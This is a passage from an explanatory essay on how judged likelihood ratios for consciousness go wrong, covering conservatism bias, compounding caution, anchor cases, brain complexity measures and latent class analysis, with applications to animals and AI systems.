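Good's guesser shows that a stable result can be badly misleading. Twenty correct digits have a ratio of 10²⁰ for extra-sensory perception, so changing the prior by a factor of a million would not change most people's conclusion. But most people who saw this would suspect a trick. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the guesser had seen the digits beforehand, the probability of 20 correct guesses without any special power is about one in a million, and the ratio falls to about a million. Varying the original numbers would not have revealed this, because cheating wasn't among the hypotheses.

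Evidence of consciousness can fail in the same way. With a prior of 20% and a total likelihood ratio of 1,000, halving the ratio only lowers the posterior from 99.6% to 99.2%. Assuming, as before, that one in ten non-conscious systems is a perfect mimic lowers it to 71%.

A bias that affects many inputs at once is just as hard to see. Suppose non-conscious animals tend wounds, make trade-offs and respond to anaesthetic twice as often as the judge of the invented animal estimated. Doubling all three false positive rates would lower the total ratio to 0.75 and the posterior to 16%. In her one-way tests of the findings, the posterior never went below 40%, because each test changed only one number. Random draws wouldn't have helped either, because the doubled rate for wound-tending, 0.8, is outside her range.

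For the same reason, agreement between the two published models is weaker support than it might seem. Chandaria and colleagues point out that in the Digital Consciousness Model, too, the result for language models depends heavily on which theories a person favours. But they took their likelihoods from that model's grades, matching each indicator to its closest equivalent, and Arvo Muñoz Morán co-wrote both papers. If the original grades understate how often non-conscious systems have self-models, for example, both models are likely to share the mistake.

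## Why judged ratios come out too weak, and when too strong

Varying numbers one at a time won't reveal a mistake that affects all of them, so it helps to know which way people usually err. Psychologists in the 1960s concluded that people change their minds too little when they see evidence, and called this conservatism. Judged likelihood ratios have a conservative bias if they are closer to 1 than the evidence warrants, which leaves the resulting probability too near the prior. The term doesn't imply caution about harm, since a conservative bias can make a conscious animal look less likely to be conscious than it should.

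### The poker-chip experiments

One bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is 30% red and 70% blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 in favour of the mostly red bag and each blue chip a ratio of 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The total ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, which makes the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag 97%.

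Ward Edwards gave this example in 1968 and reported that most people say about 70% or 80%, according to Benjamin's *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (2019). By Bayes' rule, 70% would be the right answer after a single red chip.

The laboratory results were similar. In one experiment in Edwards (1965), *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, five students each watched 24 sequences of 20 chips and gave a new probability after every draw. Most of them answered as if a 70/30 bag were somewhere between 50/50 and 56/44. In tasks of this kind, people gave answers of 0.80 to 0.90 when Bayes' rule gave more than 0.999. Their answers were fairly consistent, though, and a crude formula fitted them well:

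$$\text{ratio people act on} = (\text{correct ratio})^{c}$$

If *c* is 1, people are using the evidence correctly. If *c* is 0.5, they halve the logarithm of the ratio, so they treat a ratio of 100 as 10. Someone who says 70% in the example above has a *c* of 0.25.

Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that the bias didn't depend on the prior, and that it was smaller when each chip was weaker evidence. Benjamin later pooled many such experiments, with these averages for *c*:

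| Task | All experiments | Only those that paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chips shown together, any number | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Chips shown in sequence, final answer | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| A single chip | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The last row is the most relevant to someone who judges indicators of consciousness one at a time and has a computer multiply the ratios. It is also the least certain, because it is based on 16 problems, only seven of them from experiments that paid participants for accuracy.

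A mild bias in each ratio can produce a large error when there are many findings. Suppose 20 independent findings each have a true ratio of 2, and a judge gives each of them 1.5. The product should be 1,048,576, but she gets 3,325, which is too small by a factor of 315. If her prior was 1 in 100,000, her posterior is 3% when it should be 91%. The error is smaller with only four findings, as with the invented animal, where halving the logarithm of every ratio lowers the posterior from 60% to 38%.

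### Why people might do this

Psychologists have three main explanations, and they matter here because multiplying judged ratios fully corrects only one of them.

People may misjudge how probable the evidence is. In a 1968 experiment that Benjamin describes, 24 students first gave posteriors for samples of three, five or eight chips, and then said how often they would expect each possible sample. For the larger samples, their expectations were too evenly spread. But when the experimenters applied Bayes' rule to those expectations, errors included, they got almost exactly the posteriors the students had given, so the students were combining their beliefs correctly.

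This kind of error can be large. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked about two decks of cards, one with two-thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one-third. The median answers hardly changed with the number of cards:

| Cards drawn | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*, 2 *b* | 68% | 80% |
| 8 *a*, 4 *b* | 70% | 94% |
| 40 *a*, 20 *b* | 70% | 99.9999% |

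People seem to have judged by the proportion of *a* cards, which was always two-thirds, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many more *a* cards there are than *b* cards. Someone may likewise treat a chatbot's having 15 of 20 indicators as equally strong evidence as its having 150 of 200, because both are three-quarters.

A second explanation is that people judge each item well enough but combine the items badly. Edwards mentions an unpublished study by H. C. A. Dale in which people chose their own probabilities for the evidence and still gave posteriors that were too moderate. Benjamin objects that people in studies like this may have been unsure of the probabilities they gave, and that the researchers usually assumed the items were independent without checking whether the participants thought so. If a participant thought two reports came from the same source, she was right to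 change her probability less.

Or people may dislike giving extreme answers, as Du Charme (1969) argued in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*. According to Benjamin, people's odds in Du Charme's experiments were close to correct when the correct odds were moderate, and not extreme enough only when the correct odds were more extreme, even after a single observation. But a dislike of extreme answers can't be the whole explanation, because people gave less extreme answers after drawing 10 red chips out of 17 than after drawing 3 out of 3. The two samples are equally strong evidence, since red leads by three in both.

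Having a computer multiply the judged ratios avoids the errors people make when they combine evidence themselves. It also partly avoids their dislike of extreme answers, because a judge who never sees the total can't shy away from it, although she may still be reluctant to write down 200 for one strong finding. It doesn't correct misjudged evidence. If a judge is wrong about how often non-conscious animals tend their wounds, that error carries through to the total.

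### Weak evidence often looks too strong

Conservatism had an exception from the beginning. In Edwards's first experiment, people watched a mock radar display on which dots showed where objects would land. They had to say whether the objects were enemy, friendly, meteors or decoys. When his team changed the probabilities so that the dots were almost useless as evidence, people's answers became too extreme.

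Later experiments show how this happens. Griffin and Tversky asked people about samples of 12 draws from two sources with known success rates. The rates were 60% and 25% in one set of problems, which made the evidence strong, and 60% and 50% in the other, which made it weak.

| Successes | Strong evidence: people said | Correct | Weak evidence: people said | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
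| 8 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

People gave nearly the same answers in both sets. They paid attention to the number of successes and far too little to the difference between the two rates. This is worrying for judgments about indicators of consciousness, because the judge has to correctly estimate the difference between P(E given C) and P(E given not-C).

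Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler have since argued that this is a general pattern. They suggest that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how much to change their beliefs, so they change them by a moderate amount however strong the evidence is. They found that people inferred too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets.

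Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured what they call cognitive uncertainty by asking people how sure they were that their answers were close to the best possible ones. People who were less sure gave answers closer to a default, often 50:50. If that also applies to likelihood ratios, the harder a ratio is to judge, the closer the answer will be to some familiar value, and every ratio for consciousness is hard to judge.

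Suppose a judge thinks of 2 as a typical ratio, and always settles halfway, on the log scale, between 2 and the correct value. She would give a ratio of 10 to an indicator whose correct ratio is 50, and about 1.5 to one whose correct ratio is 1.1. Whether her total is too weak or too strong depends on which indicators are on her list. With 20 independent indicators whose correct ratios are 1.1 each, the product should be about 7, but she would get about 2,700. So if her list has many weak indicators, her total can be far too strong even though she understates every strong one.

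### When a moderate answer is the right one

Edwards told his students what was in the bags, but he noticed that they behaved as though they didn't believe him. Outside a laboratory, such doubt would often be sensible. *The importance of being conservative* offers a proof that ignoring dependence between pieces of evidence is likely to make the posterior odds too extreme. Treating unreliable data as reliable also makes them too extreme. The article argues that both problems are very common, so a habit of changing the odds less than Bayes' rule seems to require may serve people well.

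The effect of unreliability is easy to underestimate. Suppose that half of conscious animals and 0.5% of non-conscious ones have some property, so that finding it has a ratio of 100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the study was so bad that it would have reported the property whatever the animal was like. The ratio for the *report* is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.005 + 0.1} = \frac{0.55}{0.1045} \approx 5.3$$

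The same doubt lowers the invented animal's wound-tending ratio only from 2 to about 1.8. A neglected rival explanation has much the same effect, because it sets a minimum for the false positive rate. So a judge who shrinks strong ratios and mostly leaves weak ones alone might be biased, or she might be allowing for bad studies and unknown rival explanations. Readers can't tell which from her numbers alone, so she should write down whether she has already made such an allowance, or someone may make it again.

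### Caution on purpose

Sometimes people choose low numbers deliberately. In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and they suggest one in a thousand as a threshold. For each of a dozen conditions that various theories say consciousness requires, they estimate the chance that the condition is necessary and the chance that AI systems will still fail to meet it in 2030. They choose numbers that they consider unfavourable to AI consciousness, and still get a chance of at least one in a thousand.

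Caution of this kind compounds quickly, even when each adjustment is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 12 conditions has a 50% chance of being necessary and a 50% chance of being unmet. Each then has a 25% chance of ruling out consciousness, and if the conditions are independent, the chance that none does is 0.75¹², or 3.2%. If someone raises the 50% figures to 60% and 70% to be careful, the chance falls to 0.58¹², or 0.14%, which is 22 times smaller. Treating the conditions as independent probably lowers the result too. If either all 12 conditions ruled out consciousness or none did, the original figures would give 75%.

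This is fine for Sebo and Long's purpose. They want to show that the chance exceeds a low threshold, and if it does so even with unfavourable numbers, fair ones would put it further above the threshold. The argument fails against a critic who is 99.95% sure that consciousness requires living cells, because she must put the chance below one in a thousand whatever she thinks about the other conditions. It would be a mistake to quote one in a thousand as their best estimate, or to use it to calculate how much to spend on AI welfare.

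Risk assessors have argued about the same thing for decades. In 1993 David Burmaster and Robert Harris criticised assessments of American toxic-waste sites that took a high value for each of several quantities and multiplied them together, because the result was far more extreme than any of the inputs. Alison Cullen studied the effect further in 1994. Its size depends on how many inputs there are and how uncertain each one is. If *n* independent inputs are equally uncertain and roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, and the assessor sets each one 1.645 standard deviations above its middle (the 95th percentile), the product is

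$$1.645 \times \sqrt{n}$$

standard deviations above *its* middle. With two inputs, that is the 99th percentile. With four, it is about the 99.95th, so an assessor who meant to allow for a 1-in-20 case has allowed for a 1-in-2,000 case. If one input is much more uncertain than the rest, the effect is smaller.

The judge of the invented animal would have this problem if she reported 0.62, the product of the low ends of her four ranges, as a cautious estimate. If the ranges were independent 90% intervals, each ratio would have a 5% chance of being below the value she used, but the total would have only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being below 0.62. If the same single doubt lay behind all four ranges, the chance for the total would also be 5%. To report a cautious total, she should work out the distribution of the total and then choose a percentile from it.

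She would also have to decide which mistake to guard against, since Chandaria and colleagues describe serious harms from either one. If people wrongly decide that an AI system is conscious, they may divert resources from humans and animals, or give the system rights that make it harder to monitor and test. If they wrongly decide that it isn't, they may create suffering on an enormous scale, because AI systems can be copied and run at high speed. A low ratio guards against the first mistake but makes the second more likely, and a high ratio does the opposite.

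It is better to estimate the ratio as accurately as possible and apply caution when making the decision. Suppose failing to protect a conscious animal would be nine times as bad as protecting one that isn't conscious. Then a regulator should protect any animal with more than a 10% chance of being conscious, because at 10% the two expected harms are equal. If the judge has also raised her ratios to be safe, the regulator will count the same concern twice. For an animal whose probability should be 5%, raising each of four ratios by a quarter gives 11%, which is enough to change the decision.

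### Are the published models too weak?

In the Digital Consciousness Model, all the evidence about humans gives a combined ratio of about 28. If that were a true likelihood ratio, non-conscious systems would show the whole human profile, including language, planning, self-knowledge and a brain, one twenty-eighth as often as conscious systems do. That seems far too often. The ratios on the individual stances are modest too. From a prior of 1/6, the lowest posterior for humans, 0.60, implies a ratio of 7.5, and the highest, 0.96, implies 120. Averaging over the stances therefore isn't the main reason the combined ratio is low.

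Shiller and colleagues give four reasons why the human result looks low and say that only one suggests a worrying weakness in the model.

- The model ignores evidence from outside its list, above all each person's introspective knowledge that she is conscious. The question it answers is how likely consciousness would be in an unfamiliar species with the same indicators.
- The prior is low. Starting from 0.5, humans reach 0.95.
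- Some stances may give humans low scores because the theories behind them are wrong.
- The list may leave out some of the key evidence.

The first is fair, but it explains only why 0.85 is lower than our actual confidence and doesn't weaken the listed evidence. The second explains a low posterior, not a low ratio. For the third, they give the example of experts who doubt whether humans have the architecture that global workspace theory requires. But the team filled in the human indicators itself and considered its answers uncontroversial, so expert doubt can't have contributed much here. The fourth looks like the most serious and is presumably the one they have in mind.

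A fifth possibility, which they don't mention, is that the values they gave to the grades are too small. No single feature can get a ratio above about 45, so a judge who thinks a feature deserves 1,000 can't give it that ratio. The human result also dropped sharply when the team merged its grades, which suggests that the values assigned to the grades matter a lot. The model counts some overlapping evidence more than once, which should make the human ratio too large. The ratio is only 28 even so, which suggests that something else is lowering it quite a lot.

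Shiller and colleagues could help separate the effects of weak grades and missing indicators by setting the model to treat it as certain that humans have every feature that counts in favour of consciousness. If the ratio rose sharply, the indicators would be the main problem, because they would have left it uncertain whether humans have those features. If the ratio stayed low, the links between the features and consciousness would be too weak. Shiller and colleagues plan to examine the features' probabilities in future work.

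Theory weights can have a similar bias. In a comment on Shiller, Clatterbuck and colleagues' *Introduction to the Digital Consciousness Model (DCM)* (2026), a reader complains that people hardly ever give a model less than a tenth of an equal share of the weight, even when it deserves almost none. His example is a group of seven-year-olds guessing the exponent for how gravity weakens with distance, which is −2. If 60% of the children choose −2, 20% choose −20 and 20% choose −200, the average is about −45. Cutting the weight of each wrong answer to a tenth of an equal share only brings the average to about −9.

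The objection is less damaging for probabilities than for exponents, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, whereas an exponent can be −200. Giving a theory a weight of 3% can't change the average probability by more than 0.03, though that can still be a large part of a small average. The cognitive complexity stance gives 2024 language models a probability of 0.57, so with one-thirteenth of the weight it adds 0.044 to their average. If it deserved a weight of 0.001, it would add less than 0.001. Nearly equal weights pull every average towards the middle, which raises the figure for language models and lowers the figure for humans.

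Some of this is deliberate. Derek Shiller replied that he has a favourite stance and thinks he has good reasons for it, but he didn't try to get it more weight. The team wants a result that people who disagree could accept as a consensus. That aim is sensible, but it means the average describes a divided field. A reader with good evidence against some of the theories should expect to end up further from the middle.

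In the five-level model, Chandaria and colleagues deliberately made each indicator count for more than in the Digital Consciousness Model. They treat the scores of 1.000 for the human and 0.000 for the thermostat as checks of face validity, meaning that the results look right. These scores show that the ratios are strong enough for those two cases, but not whether they are too strong. Even if each of the 37 indicators had a ratio of only 1.5, their product would be more than 3 million, and larger ratios would still give 1.000. The fly's score of 0.913 is more informative, because the fly has far fewer indicators than the human. That score might be right, but it might also come from counting overlapping indicators as separate evidence.

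### Repairing the numbers

A wider answer scale helps a little. Edwards's team had 15 students answer in three ways. One group spread 100 washers over two pegs to show probabilities, another said the odds aloud, and a third set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The groups treated a 70/30 bag as if it were 55/45, 56/44 and 57/43 respectively. Odds worked better than probabilities, but most of the bias remained. For a model that uses grades in words, the equivalent would be to add a grade above "overwhelming", which is easy to do and lets judges report a stronger view if they hold one.

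Training people to be bolder is riskier. Benjamin describes an experiment in which Donnell and DuCharme told people the correct posterior after each of 60 problems. Their conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten. But when the experimenters gave them a new kind of problem that untrained people usually get right, their answers were too extreme. They had learned to give more extreme answers without getting better at judging evidence.

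Another repair is to rescale, by dividing the logarithm of each judged ratio by an estimate of *c*. The difficulty is choosing *c*. The total ratio for the invented animal is 6, and Benjamin's averages would change it as follows:

| Source of *c* | *c* | Corrected ratio | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chips, paid | 0.86 | 8.0 | 67% |
| Single chips, all | 0.70 | 12.9 | 76% |
| Any number of chips, paid | 0.38 | 112 | 97% |
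| Any number of chips, all | 0.20 | 7,776 | over 99.9% |

Using the last two rows would be a mistake, because they correct for errors in combining evidence, which she has already avoided by multiplying. The first two rows are more reasonable, but they come from tasks in which people knew what was in the bags.

Using a single value of *c* also assumes that the judge understates weak and strong evidence in the same proportion, which Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler's results contradict. If she settles halfway between 2 and the correct ratio on a log scale, her *c* looks like 0.5, so someone might correct her by squaring every ratio. Her 10 then becomes 100 when the correct ratio is 50, and her 1.5 becomes about 2.2 when the correct ratio is 1.1. Every corrected ratio is twice what it should be, so over 20 indicators the combined ratio is too large by a factor of about a million.

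One could instead choose the scale that makes humans come out right. For the Digital Consciousness Model, with its prior of 1/6, this gives roughly:

| Probability wanted for humans | Logarithms multiplied by | Chickens | 2024 language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (as published) | 1 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 1.9 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Rescaling strengthens the evidence against language models along with the evidence for chickens. The results also depend on whether the target probability that humans are conscious is 99% or 99.9%, though that choice hardly matters for humans. If the human ratio is low because the list leaves out some human evidence, there is no reason to strengthen the evidence about chickens or language models.

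Shiller mentions that the human result could instead be used to set the prior, by deciding what a system with all the indicators should score and working backwards. His team didn't do this, though he says it would probably have reconsidered its prior of 1/6 if the results had been really implausible across the board. With a ratio of 28, humans would need a prior of about 78% to reach 99%. Giving every system that prior would put 2024 language models at about 60%, and even ELIZA at about 10%. If the ratios are too weak, raising the prior hides the problem for humans but creates a worse one for other systems by raising their probabilities too.

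Corrections for dependence usually weaken the ratio instead, and they have a better basis, since people can often say which findings overlap and why. Allowing for the overlap between wound-tending and the anaesthetic finding gives the judge of the invented animal a ratio of 3 and a posterior of 43%. If she then rescales with a *c* of 0.70, the ratio becomes 4.8 and the posterior 55%, close to the 60% she had before either correction. The first correction follows from her own numbers, but the second relies on an average from experiments with poker chips, so she should probably report 43% and mention that the posterior would be 55% if her ratios are as conservative as other people's.

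## Checking the numbers when the answer is never revealed

The judge of the invented animal can find mistakes even though she will never learn whether 43% or 55% was nearer the truth. Bad numbers are often inconsistent with one another or with something that people can count.

### Contradictions between the numbers

A judge's probability of C before she looks for an indicator must equal the average of her probabilities after finding it and after not finding it, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. So if finding the indicator would raise her probability, not finding it must lower it. A judge who assigns a likelihood ratio of 3 to the presence of wound-tending and 1.2 to its absence breaks this rule, because either result would make her more confident in C, and she could have raised her probability without looking.

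Anyone can run this check on a published pair of ratios. If *a* is the ratio when the indicator is present and *b* the ratio when it is absent, then

$$P(E \mid \text{not-}C) = \frac{1-b}{a-b} \qquad P(E \mid C) = a \times P(E \mid \text{not-}C)$$

Ratios of 3 and 1.2 give a false positive rate of about −0.11, which is impossible. For a feature that is moderately supportive and overwhelmingly demanding, Shiller and colleagues publish ratios of 16.5 and 0.69. These give a P(E given C) of 32% and a false positive rate of 2%, which is the rate "overwhelmingly demanding" stands for in their model. The other pairs in their table also give rates close to those their labels stand for. So the arithmetic is consistent, though 2% might still be the wrong rate for any particular feature.

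The judge should also ask whether she believes what her numbers imply together. With a prior of 1% and 20 independent indicators that each have a ratio of 3, the odds that the animal is conscious are about 35 million to 1. If she isn't nearly that sure, she has to revise the prior, the ratios, the assumption of independence or her own confidence. The same check applies to theory weights. A commenter on the forum post *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration* complains that people often guess these weights without looking at the output.

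A contradiction doesn't show where the error is. The ratios may be too strong, the indicators may overlap, the prior may be wrong, or her reluctance to accept the result may be the mistake. She may also be tempted to adjust the ratios until she likes the answer, so she should write them down before looking at the total.

Asking the same question twice reveals another kind of error. In a 2012 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 fingerprint examiners some of the same pairs of prints again after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger, and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Those were trained people looking at the same pictures, so judges of consciousness will probably be less consistent. If a judge gives a ratio of 2 in March and 4 in October, with no new evidence in between, nobody should pay attention to the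 difference between 2 and 3. The near-duplicate indicators in the Digital Consciousness Model amount to a small accidental retest. An expert who gives two of them very different probabilities is probably answering carelessly, or has read a distinction into the wording. (Consistent answers prove little, because people can repeat the same mistake.)

### Frequencies that people can count

Nobody can count how often conscious animals tend their wounds, but researchers can count how often *animals* do, and the judge's numbers imply an answer:

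$$P(E) = P(C)\,P(E \mid C) + P(\text{not-}C)\,P(E \mid \text{not-}C)$$

With her prior of 0.2 and her probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, she should expect 48% of comparable species to tend their wounds. Suppose researchers test 50 such species and find that 45 tend their wounds. At least one of her two probabilities must be wrong, because no prior can make a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.4 equal 0.9.

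The count also limits how she can revise her estimates. If she keeps her prior and raises P(E given C) to its maximum of 1, the false positive rate has to be (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875, which lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.14. To keep the false positive rate at 0.4, she would have to believe that at least 83% of these species are conscious. She can make either change or a compromise between them, but she can't keep both her prior and her ratio.

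This calculation treats the prior as the expected share of conscious species in the group. She might instead think the species are so similar that either all are conscious or none are. Then the frequency should be about 80% or about 40%, and 90% is still too high in either case. Such counts seem to be the easiest empirical check, and they work for chatbots too, since anyone can count how many of them output a statement like "I feel sad."

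### Anchor cases

An anchor case is a system whose status nearly everyone takes as settled, such as a healthy adult (conscious) or a thermostat (not conscious). If a set of judged numbers implies a 40% chance that a thermostat is conscious, most people would reject the numbers.

Modellers normally hold back some of their data and see whether the model predicts it. Shiller and colleagues can't do that, so they list six checks to use instead. Two of them are the sensitivity tests on the prior and the grades. The other four compare the model's output with what people already expect:

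- Familiar systems should get plausible scores.
- Each stance should behave in character. One that emphasises biology should rate chickens above language models, for instance.
- Features should get believable values along the way. If humans scored very low on biological similarity, something would be wrong.
- The evidence should push in the obvious direction for humans and for ELIZA.

Shiller and colleagues think the model's results for humans, chickens and ELIZA are sensible, and that this supports its evidential links and therefore its result for language models. But the chicken result is a weak test. They accept that a score of 0.49 may look suspiciously low, and they reply that some well-known theories deny that chickens are conscious and that readers who are sure birds are conscious can give those theories little weight. The reply is fair, but it leaves unclear what score would have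 counted as a failure. The check would have been stronger if the team had written down an acceptable range first.

Checking that each stance gives the results expected of it would catch a programming error or a link with the wrong sign, but not a false theory that someone has programmed correctly. The check on feature values, which the team has left for later, looks more promising because people can determine some of the features independently. A zoologist can say how similar a chicken is to a human, and an engineer can say whether a program stores memories. The team could therefore calibrate some links between indicators and features against facts, but not the links between features and consciousness.

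ELIZA is the most useful of the anchors. Its users in the 1960s were quick to credit it with understanding, although it only matched keywords and filled in scripts. If a stance had favoured both language models and ELIZA, it would have been favouring any program that chats, a problem a thermostat couldn't have revealed because it doesn't talk. None of the stances favoured both.

Chandaria and colleagues checked their five-level model on a human with all 37 indicators and a thermostat with two. Every indicator counts in favour of consciousness, so nothing can score higher than the human and very little can score lower than the thermostat. The list of indicators fixed that order, and the likelihoods affected only the sizes of the two scores.

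### Why the extremes don't settle the middle

A hypothetical model uses two features as evidence, a self-regulating body and fluent language. In version A, the body is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 40 if present and 1/40 if absent, while language is weak evidence, with ratios of 2 and 1/2. Version B swaps the two features' ratios. The prior is 0.2 in both versions.

| System | Body | Language | Version A | Version B |
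|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| Crab | Yes | No | 83% | 1% |
| Chatbot | No | Yes | 1% | 83% |
| Thermostat | No | No | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Both versions pass both anchor checks equally well but disagree completely about the crab and the chatbot. Humans have both features, so the human score depends only on the product of the two ratios, and calibrating on humans can't show how large each ratio should be. The Digital Consciousness Model has 20 features and hundreds of links, so its anchors leave far more undetermined than in this example.

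Calibration on humans is also circular in another way. Humans have all the candidate features because researchers looked for them in humans. If a modeller increases the ratios until humans score 99%, every human-like feature may become stronger evidence, whether or not it has anything to do with consciousness. For example, walking on two legs would count as evidence if it were on the list. This circularity does little harm when the question is whether the ratios as a whole are strong enough, but much more when the modeller applies the same numbers to something that has half of the features.

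Shiller and colleagues point out that a model of this kind would usually learn its links from cases. For example, if many conscious systems turned out to have some feature, that feature would count as stronger evidence in the model. But nobody can observe which systems are conscious, so, they say, the model would have to learn from something else, such as common judgements about which systems are. It would then learn what people think, including their mistakes.

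This matters for the calibrated figures that *The Economist* published in August 2026. The team's paper doesn't describe the calibration and refers readers to a recorded talk. To judge the figures, a reader would need to know which systems the team used as anchors, what scores it wanted for them, and which numbers it allowed to change. If humans and ELIZA were the only anchors, for instance, the problem in the table would remain.

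More anchors between the extremes would help, but people agree less about those. In SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*, McClelland says he believes his cat is conscious, based more on common sense than on science or philosophy. He adds that common sense has a long evolutionary history. That history included no talking machines, so there is little reason to trust common sense about them.

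The human cerebellum may be a better anchor for the "not conscious" side than a thermostat. It contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people born without one are conscious, though often clumsy. If a model gave the cerebellum a high score just for having billions of living, connected neurons, that would be some reason to doubt the model. We still can't be sure the cerebellum has no experience of its own, since it would have no way to report it.

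### A brain measure tested on people who can report

The nearest thing to a measured likelihood ratio for consciousness comes from medicine. Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced the perturbational complexity index in 2013. A magnetic pulse stimulates part of the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record how the activity spreads. The index measures how hard the resulting pattern is to compress. It is low when the response stays in one place or is the same everywhere, because such patterns compress easily, and high when many areas respond in different ways.

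In 2016 Silvia Casarotto and colleagues tested the index on 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been experiencing anything. Some were healthy, and others had brain injuries but could communicate. The conscious cases included people who were awake, dreaming, or under ketamine, which can leave someone unresponsive but having vivid experiences. The unconscious cases included people in deep sleep or under other anaesthetics who reported no experiences. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the two sets of cases perfectly.

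A false positive rate of zero gives an infinite ratio, which the data can't support because the sample was finite and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same people. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* cases is a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, so 100 unconscious cases would support a ratio of at least about 33. Some people counted as unconscious may also have had experiences and forgotten them.

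The team then tested 81 patients who couldn't report. Of the 38 who showed slight but definite signs of awareness, 36 scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of the 43 who showed no such signs. If all 43 were unconscious, the false positive rate was 21% and the ratio about 4.5. If the nine were conscious and the other 34 weren't, there were no false positives, and even allowing for the small sample the ratio was at least about 11. Choosing between these figures requires knowing whether the nine patients were conscious, which is what the test was meant to find out.

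Some independent evidence suggests that such patients can be conscious. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands. When asked to imagine an action such as playing tennis, 60 of them showed matching brain activity. The same scans detected such activity in only 43 of the 112 patients who visibly could follow commands. Failing the scan therefore has a likelihood ratio for consciousness of at least about 0.62, which is weak evidence that a patient is unconscious.

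### Moving outwards from agreed cases

The index shows how researchers might extend a test gradually. They validate it on people who can report their experiences, apply it to patients who can't, and then try it on other mammals. In 2021 Alessandro Arena and colleagues used a version with implanted electrodes in rats and found that complexity fell under general anaesthesia. The natural-kind strategy for testing consciousness also starts from agreed cases and works outwards.

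Each step adds some doubt. Suppose a test has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate in the first population, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. Suppose also that each step has a 10% chance of making the test stop tracking consciousness, after which it comes out positive half the time whether or not the system is conscious.

| Steps from the first population | Chance the test still works | Ratio of a positive result |
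|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 19 |
| 1 | 90% | 9.5 |
| 2 | 81% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.3 |

Supporters of the strategy would reply that researchers learn something at every step. If several different tests still agree in rats, they are more likely to be measuring the same thing there as in humans, so the 10% should shrink. That seems right as long as the tests wouldn't all fail together. A chatbot has no cortex to stimulate, so the index can't be measured in the usual way, and imitation could mislead most behavioural tests in the same way. Researchers could calculate how complex a program's response to a disturbance is, but the cut-off of 0.31 would be meaningless for a program because it was set using recordings from human scalps.

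### Estimating error rates without a gold standard

The idea that agreement between tests is informative has a precise form. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the accuracy of two tests without knowing who has the disease. They used results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the tine test, in two very different populations:

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
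|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Each column has four counts, and the last follows from the other three and the total, so the table supplies six independent quantities. These are enough to find the six unknowns, which are the share of people with tuberculosis infection in each population and the sensitivity and false positive rate of each test. The estimated shares are 2.7% and 72%. The Mantoux test has a sensitivity of 96.6% and a false positive rate of 0.7%, which gives a ratio of about 144, and the tine test has a ratio of about 61.

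This is called latent class analysis, because it sorts people into classes that nobody observes. It seems well suited to consciousness research, where a researcher could record two indicators in two groups of species and solve for the likelihood ratios.

The method assumes that the two tests err independently given the true class, and that each is equally accurate in both populations. Neither assumption is safe for consciousness, because indicators often share a cause and their false positive rates depend on the reference population. With only two tests and two populations, solving the six equations uses all the data, leaving none to check the assumptions. The equations also have a second solution, with the class labels swapped, that fits equally well. Doctors can discard it because they know roughly which people are ill.

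An invented example shows how badly this can go. Researchers check 100 species in each of two groups for wound-tending and for trade-offs:

| Result | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41 | 57 |
| Only wound-tending | 9 | 9 |
| Only trade-offs | 9 | 9 |
| Neither | 41 | 25 |

The equations fit perfectly. They give each indicator a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, so each has a ratio of 9 and the two together have a ratio of 81. But suppose the hidden class is flexible learners, which includes 80% of conscious species and 40% of non-conscious ones. Then wound-tending appears in 74% of conscious species and 42% of non-conscious ones, so its ratio for consciousness is about 1.8, and the ratio for both indicators together is about 2.

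With more indicators and populations, the researchers would have spare data to test whether two classes are enough. They still couldn't learn what the classes are. The data above would look the same if the hidden class were consciousness, so the judge would have to decide between the two interpretations on other grounds.

The method may work better when applied to the experts who report which indicators a system has. Each expert is then a test, and the hidden fact is whether the indicator is present. Shiller and colleagues considered a similar approach, treating the experts' answers as evidence about an indicator rather than as the truth. They decided against it because they had so few experts that their own assumptions about the experts' accuracy would have dominated the result.

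### Predictions by rival theorists

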